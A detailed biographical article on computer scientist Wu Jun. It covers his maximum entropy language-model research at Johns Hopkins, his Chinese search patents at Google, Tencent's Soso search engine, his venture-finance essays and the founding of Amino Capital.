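# Wu Jun (吴军): his career in speech research, Google, Tencent, venture investing and popular writing

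## What did Wu Jun study at Tsinghua and Johns Hopkins?

Wu Jun (吴军, usually Jun Wu in English) is a computer scientist, venture investor and author who writes mainly in Chinese. He trained in speech recognition at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He joined Google in 2002, was a vice-president of the Chinese internet company Tencent from 2010 to 2012, returned to Google until 2014 and then co-founded the venture firm Amino Capital. These career dates come from *Jun Wu*, a profile published by SVIEF, a Silicon Valley entrepreneurs' forum, when he was its chairman. His publisher, his firm and his hosts wrote much of what is in print about him, so these accounts should be checked against other sources. For his years as a researcher, those sources are his papers, a colleague's thesis, a grant record and a competitor's assessment.

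### Tsinghua

SVIEF lists two Tsinghua degrees for Wu, a bachelor's in computer science and a master's in electronic engineering, but gives no years. In *数学之美 系列三* (2006), one of a series of essays on "the beauty of mathematics" for Google's Chinese blog, Wu wrote that he first met the hidden Markov model almost twenty years earlier, in Tsinghua's course on stochastic processes, so he was studying there around 1986 or 1987. (A hidden Markov model is a statistical method for inferring a sequence that can't be observed, such as the words a speaker intended, from one that can be recorded, such as the sounds.) At the time he could not think what the model was for. Some years later he took up speech recognition under Wang Zuoying (王作英), who gave him several dozen papers to read, and he found that they relied mainly on the same model.

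A journal record confirms the link with Wang. *汉语信息熵和语言模型的复杂度* (Wu and Wang, 1996) covers the entropy of Chinese, or how unpredictable Chinese text is on average, and the perplexity of language models, which is explained below. The paper appeared in the tenth issue of *Acta Electronica Sinica* for 1996, the year Wu left for the United States, so he had started on the subject of his doctorate before he got there. According to the publisher's note to his book on universities, *大学之路* (2015), he also taught at Tsinghua, but the note doesn't give his post or the dates.

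### The Center for Language and Speech Processing

Wu described his Hopkins years in a commencement speech there in May 2023, which NetEase (2023) published in Chinese and English under the title *我的三堂人生课*. He arrived in 1996 with two suitcases, a few hundred dollars and a scholarship, and received a master's degree in 1998. He did his research at the Center for Language and Speech Processing (CLSP).

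Frederick Jelinek was the dominant figure at CLSP. According to Wu's portrait of him, *数学之美 系列八* (2006), Jelinek went to IBM on sabbatical from Cornell in 1972, ended up running a speech recognition group, and stayed. While other researchers then treated recognition as a problem of artificial intelligence or pattern matching, Jelinek treated it as a problem of communication, in which a sentence goes into a noisy channel, a sound comes out, and the receiver has to recover the sentence. He left IBM in the early 1990s and, according to Wu, built up CLSP, where every summer he brought in twenty or thirty leading scientists and students from elsewhere. Wu was writing as an admirer, but Chelba (2000), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, a Hopkins thesis that Jelinek supervised, also credits Jelinek and his colleagues with pioneering the statistical approach. Chelba's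 acknowledgements include a Jun Wu among the friends thanked at CLSP.

In *数学之美 系列十五* (2006), Wu names Eric Brill as his first mentor in America. The two worked on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Brill's simple method gave every word its most common label, then listed rules for changing a label depending on the neighbouring words. It tested these rules on text that people had already labelled, kept the useful ones and repeated the process. By Wu's own assessment, nobody beat their tagger for many years. His doctoral adviser was Sanjeev Khudanpur, not Jelinek, and Wu moved to language models with him.

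### What a language model does for a recogniser

A speech recogniser starts from a recorded sound, A, and looks for the string of words, W, that most probably produced it. Chelba gives the standard rule, which is to choose the W that makes

$$P(A \mid W) \times P(W)$$

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and the acoustic model supplies it. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. That number comes from the language model, a program that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. "Their" and "there" sound alike, so the acoustic model cannot separate them and the language model has to.

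Every earlier word in a sentence could matter to the next one, but nobody has enough text to count such long histories. In the 1990s the usual solution was the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. Even then, most possible triples never appear in the training text, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion of them. Chelba cites a count in which 32% of the triples in fresh text were new to a model with a vocabulary of that size, trained on 38 million words. Extending the history to five or six words makes the shortage far worse. Chelba wrote in 2000 that essentially all attempts to improve on the trigram model over twenty years had failed, with the interesting exception of methods that used maximum entropy or a related technique to track the topic of a text.

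Researchers judge a language model in two ways. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right)$$

N is the number of words in a test text not used in training. A model that gave every word in that text a probability of 1/79 would have a perplexity of 79, as if it were choosing among 79 equally likely words. The other measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the recogniser's output divided by the number of words spoken. In Chelba's example, a speaker utters ten words. The recogniser drops an "up", twice writes "all" for "over" and inserts a "the", so it makes four errors, a rate of 40%. Users care about word error rate, but perplexity takes much less computation. The two do not always rise and fall together.

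The National Science Foundation gave Johns Hopkins $749,994, from March 1997 to February 2001, to address the trigram model's narrow view of context. The grant summary describes the "acute myopia" of existing models and a plan to add syntax and topic to them using the maximum entropy principle. *Structure and Performance of a Dependency Language Model* (Chelba, Engle and colleagues, 1997), earlier work at Hopkins whose authors included Jelinek and Khudanpur, had already used maximum entropy to bring grammatical links between words into a language model. Wu was not an author of that paper, and he joined a programme whose direction others had set.

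### Topic, head words and one formula

The main product of his doctorate is *Combining Nonlocal, Syntactic and N-gram Dependencies in Language Modeling*, a paper he and Khudanpur presented at the Eurospeech conference in Budapest in September 1999. Jun Wu is a common name, but the adviser, laboratory and conference all match what Wu said in his 2023 speech. He also said in that speech that one of his papers won Eurospeech's best paper award, but he did not name the paper, and his own account is the only source for the award.

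They open with a sentence from the *New York Times*. Its main clause is "Tax returns are escaping the scrutiny of the Internal Revenue Service", but a long phrase about Americans earning more than $100,000 a year and the biggest corporations separates "returns" from "are". A trigram model predicts "escaping" from only the two words before it, "corporations are". It would help to know that the topic is business news, which makes words like "tax", "earning" and "revenue" more likely. The grammar would help too, because it shows that the subject of "are escaping" is "returns".

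Wu and Khudanpur began by finding the topics in their training text, which held 2,200 conversation sides, each one speaker's half of a telephone call. They turned each side into a list of word weights, giving a word more weight the more often it occurred in that side and the fewer other sides contained it. A clustering program sorted the lists into 67 groups, each of which became a topic. For each topic, they then picked out the words whose frequency differed markedly from their frequency in the whole collection, which yielded 8,459 different words and about 16,000 topic-word pairs. When the recogniser runs, a first pass with an ordinary trigram model produces a rough transcript, and the program assigns the topic whose centre is nearest to it. The program chooses a topic for each utterance separately because conversations change subject. Such transcripts get more than a third of the words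 wrong, but the two had found in an earlier 1999 paper that these errors do little harm to the method.

Most earlier researchers had built a separate trigram model for each topic, which split the training text into sets that were too small. Wu and Khudanpur kept a single model and used the topic to adjust only the probabilities of individual words.

For grammar they borrowed a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, from Chelba and Jelinek. It reads from left to right, so it can help predict the next word. They used it to find head words, each of which represents a whole phrase, as "ended" represents "ended with a loss of 7 cents". In their example, the sentence so far is "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents" and the next word is "after". The last two head words, "contract" and "ended", are better clues to "after" than the last two words, "7 cents".

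Nobody had marked the correct head words in the training text, so they kept several candidate parses at each point and weighted each by its probability. A parse with probability 0.3 adds 0.3 to the count for its pair of head words and the word that follows. At recognition time, the program similarly averages over candidate parses. They discarded the rest of each parse. They admit that this loses some information, but it leaves the grammar in the same form as a trigram, two words followed by a third, so it is easy to combine with the real trigrams.

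The prediction now depends on five things: the last two words, the last two head words and the topic. No body of text is large enough to count every combination of the five. A maximum entropy model gets round this by asking for less. Its probabilities must agree with the training text on how often a word follows a given pair of words, how often it follows a given pair of head words, and how often it occurs within a given topic. Many probability distributions meet those conditions. The maximum entropy model is the most even one that does, so it adds no preference that the chosen statistics do not call for. It always has this form:

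$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-2}, w_{i-1}, h_{i-2}, h_{i-1}, t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\lambda(w_i)}\, e^{\lambda(w_{i-1},w_i)}\, e^{\lambda(w_{i-2},w_{i-1},w_i)}\, e^{\lambda(h_{i-1},w_i)}\, e^{\lambda(h_{i-2},h_{i-1},w_i)}\, e^{\lambda(t,w_i)}$$

In this formula, w stands for words, h for head words and t for the topic. Each λ is a weight learned in training for one particular combination, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one. The formula multiplies a score for the candidate word on its own by a factor for each piece of evidence, then rescales the result.

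For "escaping" in the tax sentence, the first three factors depend on how common the word is, how often it follows "are", and how often it follows "corporations are". A correct parse leaves "returns" and "are" as the last two head words, which supply two more factors, and the business topic supplies the sixth. If no weight exists for "corporations are escaping", that factor equals one and doesn't change the score. If "returns are escaping" had a weight of 0.7, a figure invented for illustration, the score would about double, because e to the power 0.7 is about 2. Wu and Khudanpur write that the grammar should also help predict "scrutiny", but that example is weaker because the two words before it are "escaping the", so a trigram model already includes the useful word, "escaping".

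### The test on telephone calls

They tested the model on Switchboard, a collection of spontaneous telephone conversations between Americans on assigned topics. The training text was 1,100 conversations, about 2.2 million words. The test set was 19 conversations, with a little over two hours of speech and about 18,000 words. A recogniser with a trigram model first produced its 100 best guesses for each utterance, and each language model being compared then rescored those guesses and chose among them. This method takes little computation, but it limits the possible gain because rescoring can't recover a word that is missing from all 100 guesses.

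| Model | Perplexity | Word error rate | Error rate, content words | Error rate where head words are not the last two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 79.0 | 38.5% | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Trigram and topic | 73.5 | 37.8% | 40.8% | 39.1% |
| Trigram and head words | 73.5 | 37.7% | 41.6% | 38.8% |
| All three | 69.9 | 37.2% | 40.4% | 38.0% |

Adding topic information alone cut the error rate by 0.7 points, and adding head words alone cut it by 0.8. Adding both cut it by 1.3, so the two gains hardly overlap. The improvement is small, roughly 230 fewer errors in 18,000 words, and part of it may not come from topic or grammar. When Wu and Khudanpur rebuilt the plain trigram as a maximum entropy model, with no new evidence in it, the error rate fell from 38.5% to 38.3%. Measured from there, the gain is 1.1 points. They call the result significant for the task but report no statistical test.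 Still, a consistent gain on messy conversational speech was worth having, because researchers had struggled for twenty years to improve on the trigram baseline.

They also checked whether the gains came where the theory predicted, and the results fit very well. Content words, which carry the subject matter, made up about 17% of the test words. On these words, the topic model cut errors by 1.4 points, twice its overall effect, and reduced perplexity from 8,941 to 3,923.

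The results of the grammar check were less clear. At about three quarters of the test positions, the last two head words are also the last two words, which partly explains why trigrams do so well. At the remaining quarter, the head-word model cut errors by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 elsewhere, and the full model cut them by 2.3 points, compared with 0.8. Wu and Khudanpur take this as support for their claim that head words carry information a trigram misses. But the perplexity figures don't show the same pattern, because the head-word model lowered perplexity by about 7% in both groups, from 78.8 to 73.1 where the words coincide and from 79.7 to 74.2 where they don't. If head words helped mainly when they were further back in the sentence, the second drop should have been larger.

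A journal version, *Maximum entropy techniques for exploiting syntactic, semantic and collocational dependencies* (2000), followed in *Computer Speech & Language* in October 2000.

### The thesis and the cost of training

By Wu's account, he was finishing his doctoral research in 1999 when he failed an oral examination he had not prepared for and had to stay on. The dot-com crash and the attacks of September 2001 then froze hiring, and Khudanpur let him remain another year to keep his student visa. In a speech to the graduates of 2023, Wu said he had received his doctorate twenty years earlier, which would be about 2003, a little after he started at Google. He did not give the thesis title in the speech. One chapter seems to have circulated separately. In an early posting of his essay on maximum entropy, on Google's Chinese blog (2006), he referred readers who wanted to build such a model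 to a file called "ch3.pdf" in his Hopkins directory.

His later papers with Khudanpur deal with the main drawback of these models, their long training time. Most of that time goes to computing Z, which requires a program to score every word in the vocabulary at every position in the training text, on each of many passes. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a text of 2.2 million words, that comes to 44 billion scores a pass. Much of this work is repetition. The histories "returns are" and "corporations are" both end in "are", so a program can compute everything that depends only on "are" once and use it for both. Others had introduced this kind of sharing, and Wu and Khudanpur extended it in a 2000 conference paper.

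In *数学之美 系列十六 (下)* (2006), Wu wrote that he had found a transformation that cut training time for most maximum entropy models by two orders of magnitude, compared with the best-known earlier algorithm. He spent over an hour deriving it at a blackboard, and his adviser agreed after thinking about it for two days. Even with this method, a model that included context, topic and grammar took three months to train on twenty of the fastest Sun workstations. Joshua Goodman of Microsoft Research, in *Classes for Fast Maximum Entropy Training*, credited the 2000 paper with a smaller speed-up of 15 times, and thought it would do little for models whose constraints overlap in more complicated ways. The two figures may use different baselines, so they don't necessarily conflict. Goodman was also presenting a rival method, with a speed-up of up to 35 times, and had not tested Wu's on the cases he doubted.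 Still, Wu's claim that the technique covered "most maximum entropy models" seems too generous.

In *Building a topic-dependent maximum entropy model for very large corpora*, Wu and Khudanpur (2002) applied the topic model to Broadcast News, a much larger collection. They trained it in stages and in separate pieces, and computed the Z values in advance so the model would run faster. They again reported better recognition than with an ordinary model of short word sequences.

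Others continued working on the problem after Wu went to Google to work on search. Alumäe and Kurimo (2010), in *Efficient estimation of maximum entropy language models with n-gram features*, released a tool that could train such models on hundreds of millions of words, and the results matched or beat well-tuned models of the older kind. Khudanpur, with Xu and Gunawardana, sped up the training of both maximum entropy and neural network models in *Efficient Subsampling for Training Complex Language Models*. Neural networks eventually replaced the method. By 2016, a speech recognition course at Columbia University was teaching grammar-based and long-distance models under the heading "Pre-2005-ish". A neural language model usually still ends in the same calculation, exponentials divided by a normalizing term, Z. But the network computes the exponent from patterns it has learned in the text,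 whereas Wu and Khudanpur had to decide beforehand to count topics and head words.

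## What did he do at Google and Tencent?

Wu started at Google in 2002 as an engineer and then became a research scientist. According to his SVIEF profile, he received a Google Engineering Award soon after he arrived for his work against search spam, the practice of building web pages to rank higher than their content deserves. The profile is the only source for the award and gives no year.

A patent is better evidence that he worked on this kind of problem. Wu's co-inventors on Google's *Systems and methods for detecting commercial queries* (2013) were Amit Singhal, a senior figure in Google's ranking of results, and Matt Cutts, who became the public face of its fight against spam. The patent describes how a person searching for laser printers may not get unbiased results. One cause is the "exact match domain", a web address made of the words that buyers type. Hackney (2011), in *Google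 awarded patent on exact match domain, detecting commercial queries*, reports that the inventors proposed ways to give such keywords less value, and dates the filing to 2003. The patent doesn't prove that Google used the method, but Wu was working with important people in search quality within about a year of joining.

### Splitting Chinese into words

SVIEF also says that Wu co-founded Google's department for Chinese, Korean and Japanese search in 2003. Google had offered a Chinese interface since September 2000, according to HyperAI. It didn't solve the main difficulty of Chinese search, which is that Chinese text has no spaces between words.

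A search engine relies on an index, which lists terms and the pages that contain each one. Chen, He and colleagues, who compared Chinese retrieval methods at Berkeley in the 1990s, explain that any engine that indexes words must first divide the text into words. Li and Yuan (1998), in *Chinese Word Segmentation*, call this step segmentation and describe it as the usual first step in processing Chinese text for any purpose.

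Wu explained the problem to general readers in *数学之美 系列二*, an essay of April 2006. The simplest method scans a sentence from left to right and takes the longest dictionary word at each point. This works until the text is ambiguous. One of his examples is 发展中国家, "developing country", which should split into 发展 / 中 / 国家. But the third and fourth characters also form 中国, "China", so the method picks that word instead. A search engine making this mistake would index pages about developing countries under "China" and miss them when someone searched for "country".

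A language model can choose between the two splits by giving each a probability. Both begin with 发展, so only the later words affect the choice. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Split | Literal reading | Probability of second word, given the first | Probability of third word, given the first two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 发展 / 中 / 国家 | develop / in the midst of / country | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
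| 发展 / 中国 / 家 | develop / China / home | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The correct split scores 6,000 times as high, almost entirely because "home" rarely follows "develop China". The dictionary method misses this because it doesn't check what comes next.

Checking every possible split would take too long. Five characters have four gaps between them, each of which may or may not be a word boundary, so there are 16 possible splits. Twenty characters have more than 500,000. In his essay, Wu recommends the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the sentence once and discards partial splits that can't lead to the most probable result. If two partial splits reach the same point with the same last two words, a trigram model will score any continuation the same way for both, so the program only needs to keep the more probable one.

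Wu credits Guo Jin of Tsinghua with applying language models to word segmentation around 1990 and cutting the error rate by a factor of ten. He also explains that different uses need different splits. A translation program should keep 北京大学, "Peking University", as one word, while a speech recogniser usually splits it into "Peking" and "university". Search therefore needed its own segmenter, and Wu says his colleagues Ge Xianping and Zhu An designed and built Google's.

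### The patents

Chinese search is also complicated because many people type in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Roman letters, which software then converts into characters. Many characters share each sound, so the software has to choose between them, much as a speech recogniser has to choose between "their" and "there". Wu had worked on that problem for his doctorate.

In *Systems and methods for translating Chinese pinyin to Chinese characters*, Wu, Zhu and Zhu (2009) train a language model on Chinese documents and users' queries. Queries are useful because people search for new names and products before any dictionary lists them. The program extracts strings of characters it doesn't recognise, decides which are real words, and builds a table of probabilities for predicting words from their context. Given pinyin, it generates the character strings the pinyin could represent.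 Wu and colleagues filed the application in March 2004, and the patent office granted the patent in January 2009.

*User input classification* (2014), by the same three inventors, deals with the related problem of strings that are both valid pinyin and words in another language. "Women", for example, is also the pinyin for "we" (*wo men*). The first claim, as printed by the patent data firm RPX, covers a method that finds such a word and checks its neighbours. If they belong to a pinyin context, the program treats the word as pinyin; otherwise it leaves the word unchanged. It would therefore convert "women" to Chinese next to "xihuan" ("like") but leave it in English next to "shoes".

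Other patents apply statistics to the vocabulary itself. *Word detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) divides text from web pages into a training set and a development set and computes word probabilities from them. This helps with new words that a segmenter using a fixed dictionary would miss.

Wu has about 19 US patents from his time at Google. The publisher's page for *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science*, the English edition of one of his books, credits him with 19 from his ten years there in one paragraph and "more than ten" in another. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors using US patent records, lists over 40 patents under the name Jun Wu, but many belong to other people and cover things like loudspeakers and warning lights. It attributes 20 to Google, granted between 2009 and 2016. Several of these are follow-on patents that share a title with an earlier one,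 including three titled *Suggesting and refining user input based on original user input*. Nineteen of the Google patents have only 13 different titles, so "more than ten" is a fair count of the separate inventions.

All 19 patents also name at least one co-inventor, which casts doubt on the larger claims about him. The publisher's page says that he "invented" Google's Chinese, Japanese and Korean search algorithms, and SVIEF calls him their author. No outside source supports the claim that he did this alone. Marbridge Daily's *Rumor* (2010), a news digest item about two Google managers moving to Tencent, says one of them, Zhu Huican, helped develop search in the same three languages. Zhu had been at Google since 2000 and shares the two pinyin patents with Wu. Wu himself credits Ge and Zhu An for the segmenter, so he was one of several people who built the system. He may well have led them,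 but the patents don't show whether he did.

The biographies also differ on his rank. The publisher's page calls him a staff research scientist, while a review quoted on the same page says senior staff, the next grade up at Google. Wu signed his essays on Google's Chinese blog as a Google researcher (研究员) in August 2006 and March 2009. SVIEF introduces him as a former senior staff research scientist, then says he returned in 2012 as a principal research scientist, a higher grade. Promotions could explain most of these differences. The publisher's description of him as one of Google's earliest engineers is harder to justify, since the company was four years old when he joined.

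### Tencent and Soso

Wu left for Tencent in 2010. SVIEF describes him as the vice-president responsible for search, infrastructure, maps and search advertising, and says he helped to increase search traffic and revenue sixfold in two years. TechNode (2012), a news site covering Chinese technology, independently identifies him as the head of Soso, Tencent's search engine. Li Haixiang, a senior executive vice-president, ranked above him and supervised the search business.

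Soso was four years old but had only just begun to run on its own technology. It had used Google's search engine until September 2009 and Google's advertising system until that November, according to Marbridge Daily's *Tencent Investment in Soso Totals RMB 400-500 Mln* (2010). Tencent still described its search advertising as being in "a nascent phase of development" in its *Annual Report 2010*. Even a small gain can look like spectacular growth from such a low base.

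Tencent's own statements confirm growth in search, but not the sixfold increase. In its results for 2011, Tencent (2012) reported "substantial traffic growth" in search, especially on mobile devices, and strong growth in search advertising revenue, helped by a new system for paid advertisements, but its discussion of search gave no figure for either. For the first quarter of 2012, Tencent reported that total online advertising revenue rose 92.3% from a year earlier and named search as one of several newer products that advertisers liked. That total also includes video, social network and display advertising, so we can't use it to check the sixfold claim.

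Market estimates allow a rough check of Soso's revenue. China Internet Watch put the Chinese search market at 18.78 billion yuan in 2011 and Soso's share at 1.4%, or about 263 million yuan. A former Soso employee gave TechNode a similar figure of 300 million yuan, about 2% of Baidu's revenue. If revenue grew sixfold to reach 300 million, it started at 50 million, which is believable for a business that had just set up its own advertising system.

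The market was also growing fast. The Next Web's *China's online search market grows 78%, now worth $866 million* (2011) reports growth of 77.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2011, and China Internet Watch gives 70.4% for the year to the first quarter of 2012. (China Internet Watch also gives 11.7% for 2011 as a whole, which doesn't fit these rates and is probably an error.) At more than 70% a year, a market roughly triples in two years, so Soso could have tripled its revenue just by keeping its share. Doubling its share as well would have made the increase sixfold.

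Sixfold growth in traffic is much harder to believe. The Egg, a marketing agency, cites figures from the research company iResearch showing that searches in China rose by 23.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2011. The rise in the following quarter was 16.3%. If the market grew by about 20% a year, Soso would have had to quadruple its share of searches in two years to grow sixfold. Instead, Sogou overtook it for third place midway through Wu's time there. In October 2012, a few months after he left, Soso had 3.68% of usage, against 72.97% for Baidu, 9.64% for Qihoo and 7.83% for Sogou. TechNode wrote that Soso "never got much traction", and that Baidu and Sogou were the ones to gain when Google retreated from mainland China in 2010.

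These figures do not refute the claim outright, because SVIEF doesn't say which traffic it means. A sixfold rise on mobile phones alone would be more plausible. Tencent believed Soso was one of the top two search engines on mobile, where TechNode also ranked it second.

Tencent spent heavily on this growth, putting 400 to 500 million yuan into Soso by April 2010. In November 2011 its chief technology officer, Jeff Xiong, said that research and development had cost 1.2 billion yuan over five years and that the company had budgeted nearly another billion for 2012, according to Marbridge Daily's *Tencent to Invest RMB 1 Bln in Soso Next Year* (2011). Tencent therefore seems to have spent more on Soso in those 19 months than in the four years before April 2010. Xiong hoped Soso would make a profit within two to three years and become one of China's two leading search engines.

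Soso didn't get that long. Tencent reorganised the whole company in May 2012 (*Annual Report 2012*), and TechNode reports that Wu left shortly afterwards. Li resigned later that year. Tencent moved Soso's maps and advertising teams into its mobile division and sent the remaining engineers to a support team, though many chose to leave. In September 2013 it paid $448 million for 36.5% of Sogou and let Sogou absorb Soso (TechNode, 2013). The South China Morning Post described the deal as an attempt to compete for second place, which Xiong had wanted Soso to reach (*Tencent teams up with Sohu to vie for No 2 spot*). Tencent eventually took over Sogou in a merger (Ge, *Sogou founder Wang Xiaochuan steps down as CEO following acquisition by Tencent*), and by December 2021 it was fitting Sogou into its own structure (Lv, 2021, *Tencent Puts Ex-Didi Chuxing CTO in Charge of New Unit*).

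It is hard to judge how much of this was Wu's responsibility. TechNode attributed Soso's weakness mainly to how people used it, not to its search algorithms. People mostly used Soso through search boxes inside Tencent's other products, to look for music or posts by their contacts, and such searches bring in little advertising. For subjects that advertisers pay for, such as weight loss, they went to Baidu. Qihoo went from 1.13% of usage to 9.64% in two months by making its own engine the default on a start page that 89 million people visited every day. Given the effect of that default setting, better ranking alone would probably not have been enough for Soso.

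### Answering questions at Google

Wu returned to Google in 2012 and, according to SVIEF, led its work on automatic question answering until 2014. A question-answering system tries to return the answer itself instead of a list of pages. It can answer "How high is Everest?" by looking up a number in a database, but "Why is the sky blue?" is harder because the answer is an explanation, and thousands of pages give it in different words.

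SVIEF's profile doesn't describe Wu's design, but systems of this kind commonly work in stages. The program first classifies the question, so that it looks for a cause if the question asks "why". It then runs an ordinary search, splits the best pages into sentences and scores each one. A sentence scores well if it shares words with the question, contains explanatory language such as "because", or makes a point found on many other pages. "Air scatters blue light more than red light" could score highly on the last test without mentioning the sky. Finally, the program picks a few of the best sentences, removes repetition and puts the rest in a sensible order. A language model can help by rejecting combinations that read badly.

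The program measures agreement between pages, not truth, so it could repeat a common mistake, such as the belief that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

SVIEF says that Wu developed the world's first online service for automatically answering "complicated questions". He was certainly not the first to put question answering online, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's START system has answered questions on the web since 1993, and Wolfram Alpha opened in 2009. IBM's Watson, which was not a public web service, beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. The claim therefore depends on the meaning of "complicated", which SVIEF doesn't define. The earlier systems mainly handled facts and calculations, so a service that composed explanations for the general public could have been new. But the profile doesn't include a product name or launch date, and none of the 19 patent titles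 mentions question answering.

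## What is known of his work as a venture investor?

Wu left Google in 2014 and, according to SVIEF, co-founded the venture firm Amino Capital (丰元资本) the same year. Many sources describe the firm, but they contain little about what Wu did there. He set out his own views on investing in essays for Google's Chinese blog in September and October 2008, while he was a researcher there. The essays form a chapter of his book *浪潮之巅* (*On Top of Tides*).

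The essays also show that he knew the business before he joined it. In one, Wu recalls that a friend who ran a venture fund took him to hear a student pitch phone software. He writes that whenever founders told him about their inventions, he first asked how they would turn one dollar into fifty. He doesn't mention investing his own money.

### How a fund makes its money

A venture fund buys shares in young companies. It takes no collateral, and if a company fails, the founders owe it nothing. Wu argued that venture investing developed in the United States after the Second World War because the country had spare capital, strong universities, immigrants willing to take risks, and credit records that let investors trust strangers. He put the average return at about 15% a year, compared with 7% for shares on the stock market.

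Venture funds get their money mostly from institutions, such as university endowments, and from very rich people. Wu explains that the venture firm adds some of its own money and, as general partner, chooses the investments. The other investors are limited partners, who share the profits but don't manage the fund. A fund usually lasts about ten years and invests in a dozen or more companies. Wu says that funds stay below 500 investors because American law would otherwise make them publish their accounts.

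The general partner charges about 2% a year for running costs and typically takes 20% of any profit above a basic return, such as 8%. In Wu's example, a fund grows by 20% in a year, so the general partner receives

$$2\% + 20\% \times (20\% - 8\%) = 4.4\%$$

and the limited partners keep 15.6%. Wu considered this very expensive. If his 15% average is a figure before fees, the same formula leaves investors with 11.6%, still well above the return on shares. But most funds may not earn the average. In a later essay, Wu describes how the famous firms keep getting stronger, because they know more good managers and can more easily find buyers for their companies.

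### From angel money to the stock market

Wu uses an invented startup to show how companies raise money. Two engineers, Sam and Johnny, spend their evenings and weekends in a garage working on a technique that makes wireless links fifty times faster. They apply for a patent and bring in a friend, Dick, to write a business plan. They go to an angel investor, a wealthy person who backs companies too small for a large venture firm. The investor and the founders value the work at $2 million, and his group puts in $500,000.

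The angel invests on the condition that he joins the board and that the founders leave their jobs and pay themselves no more than $4,000 a month until new money arrives. The founders also receive their shares gradually over four years, so anyone who leaves early gets only some of them.

Six months later the founders have a prototype and no money left. Sequoia, one of the best-known venture firms, then invests. Once the company has a customer, Sequoia and two other firms invest in a larger round. Two years after that, the company goes public.

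| Stage | Value before new money | Price per share | New money | Total shares afterwards | Founders' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | $2 million | $0.20 | $0.5 million | 15 million | 67% |
| Sequoia | $15 million | $1 | $5 million | 21 million | 48% |
| Three venture firms | $105 million | $5 | $15 million | 24 million | 42% |
| Stock market | $600 million | $25 | $150 million | 30 million | 33% |

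The totals include shares set aside for staff. The last column, calculated from Wu's figures, counts only the founders' original 10 million shares. The founders' stake halves, but its value rises from $2 million to $250 million. The angels' shares end up worth 125 times their purchase price, those from Sequoia's first purchase 25 times, and those from the last private round only five times.

Wu advises founders to raise only what each stage requires. In his example, investors put in a total of $20.5 million and own about 44% of the company just before it lists. He calculates that they would have owned more than 80% if the founders had raised all of that money at the first valuation.

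He admits that real companies rarely have such an easy time. A friend of his worked at a semiconductor company that spent nearly $100 million without making a profit, then had to accept new money at a thirtieth of its previous valuation. Wu also warns that investors and founders can fall out, in which case the side with more votes wins. Investors may want to close a struggling company or sell it cheaply while the founders want to keep going, or they may want to list a company that is doing well sooner than the founders do.

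### What investors refuse

The student with the phone software had already earned about $100,000 by selling it online. Wu's friend thought he was able and the software was good, but still turned him down, for reasons that Wu sets out in numbers. A phone maker might pay eight cents a phone to preinstall the program. If the student won 20% of a market of a billion phones a year, kept 15% of his revenue as profit, and investors valued the company at 20 times its profit, it would be worth

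$$200 \text{ million} \times \$0.08 \times 15\% \times 20 = \$48 \text{ million}$$

(Wu gives the annual revenue as $20 million, but his profit figure is consistent only with $16 million.) According to Wu, a company had to be worth at least $100 million to list in the United States, so this one never could. His friend suggested that the student try angel investors.

Wu's calculation rests on his assumption that the software could spread only through phone makers. But Apple had opened its App Store two months before the essay appeared, which let developers sell directly to phone owners, so the limit was much less firm than he thought.

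Venture funds look for enormous returns because a few successes have to cover the losses from the failures. A friend in the business told Wu that the Sequoia fund that backed Google had raised over a billion dollars and that Google was its only success. By Wu's figures, a $10 million investment in Google became $5 billion. A return of less than $1 billion would have left the whole fund with a loss.

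He therefore advised founders to choose something new that a giant like Microsoft or Google was unlikely to do itself. The idea needed customers who were ready to buy, a product that was cheap to reproduce, room to grow exponentially for years, and a revolutionary technology or business model. His model case was PayPal, whose technology was nothing special but which let people shop online without giving sellers their card details. He thought solar cells were a bad choice because making them required expensive chip-making equipment, and the world had little of it to spare. The solar industry has since grown enormously, so he was wrong about that limit.

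Not all investors applied such tests. Some cautious funds refused any company that was small, unprofitable or growing unsteadily. At the other extreme, Wu tells of an angel investor from Taiwan who didn't understand three founders' plans and hired a face reader to inspect them. The reading was favourable, she invested $500,000, and the company later sold for billions.

### Who founded Amino, and when?

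Wu had worked with one of his partners, Huican Zhu, for years. They shared the two pinyin patents at Google, and The Org's *Huican Zhu* describes Zhu as a pioneer of Google's image search. From 2010 to 2012 Zhu was Tencent's chief architect and general manager of infrastructure. Wu was at Tencent in the same years and his responsibilities included infrastructure, so Zhu may well have reported to him.

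Larry Li, also known as Qiang Li, has degrees from Tsinghua and the University of Florida, according to *Mr Larry Li*, his teaching profile at the University of Hong Kong, which lists no job at Google or Tencent. According to Massinvestor, a database of venture firms, he and some friends had set up an angel fund that backed the video-call company Zoom in 2011.

Massinvestor and PipelineRoad's *Amino Capital*, a profile that draws on the deal database Crunchbase, both date Amino itself to 2012. China Institute's *Sue Xu*, a speaker's biography, gives the same year for when Xu, now a managing partner, joined the firm. SVIEF gives 2014 for Wu, and VCBeast's *Amino Capital* gives both years on one page. The use of two names, ZPark and Amino, doesn't explain the difference, since SVIEF and SVOD's *Sue Xu*, a conference biography, both treat them as the same company.

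Most likely the firm began in 2012 and Wu started working there when he left Google two years later. He could have been involved from the beginning, since Massinvestor credits the founding to more than 80 technology executives and innovators from Google, Tencent and elsewhere. Zonebourse, a financial data site, calls Wu a founder but omits him from its list of the 2012 founders, which includes Li twice under different names.

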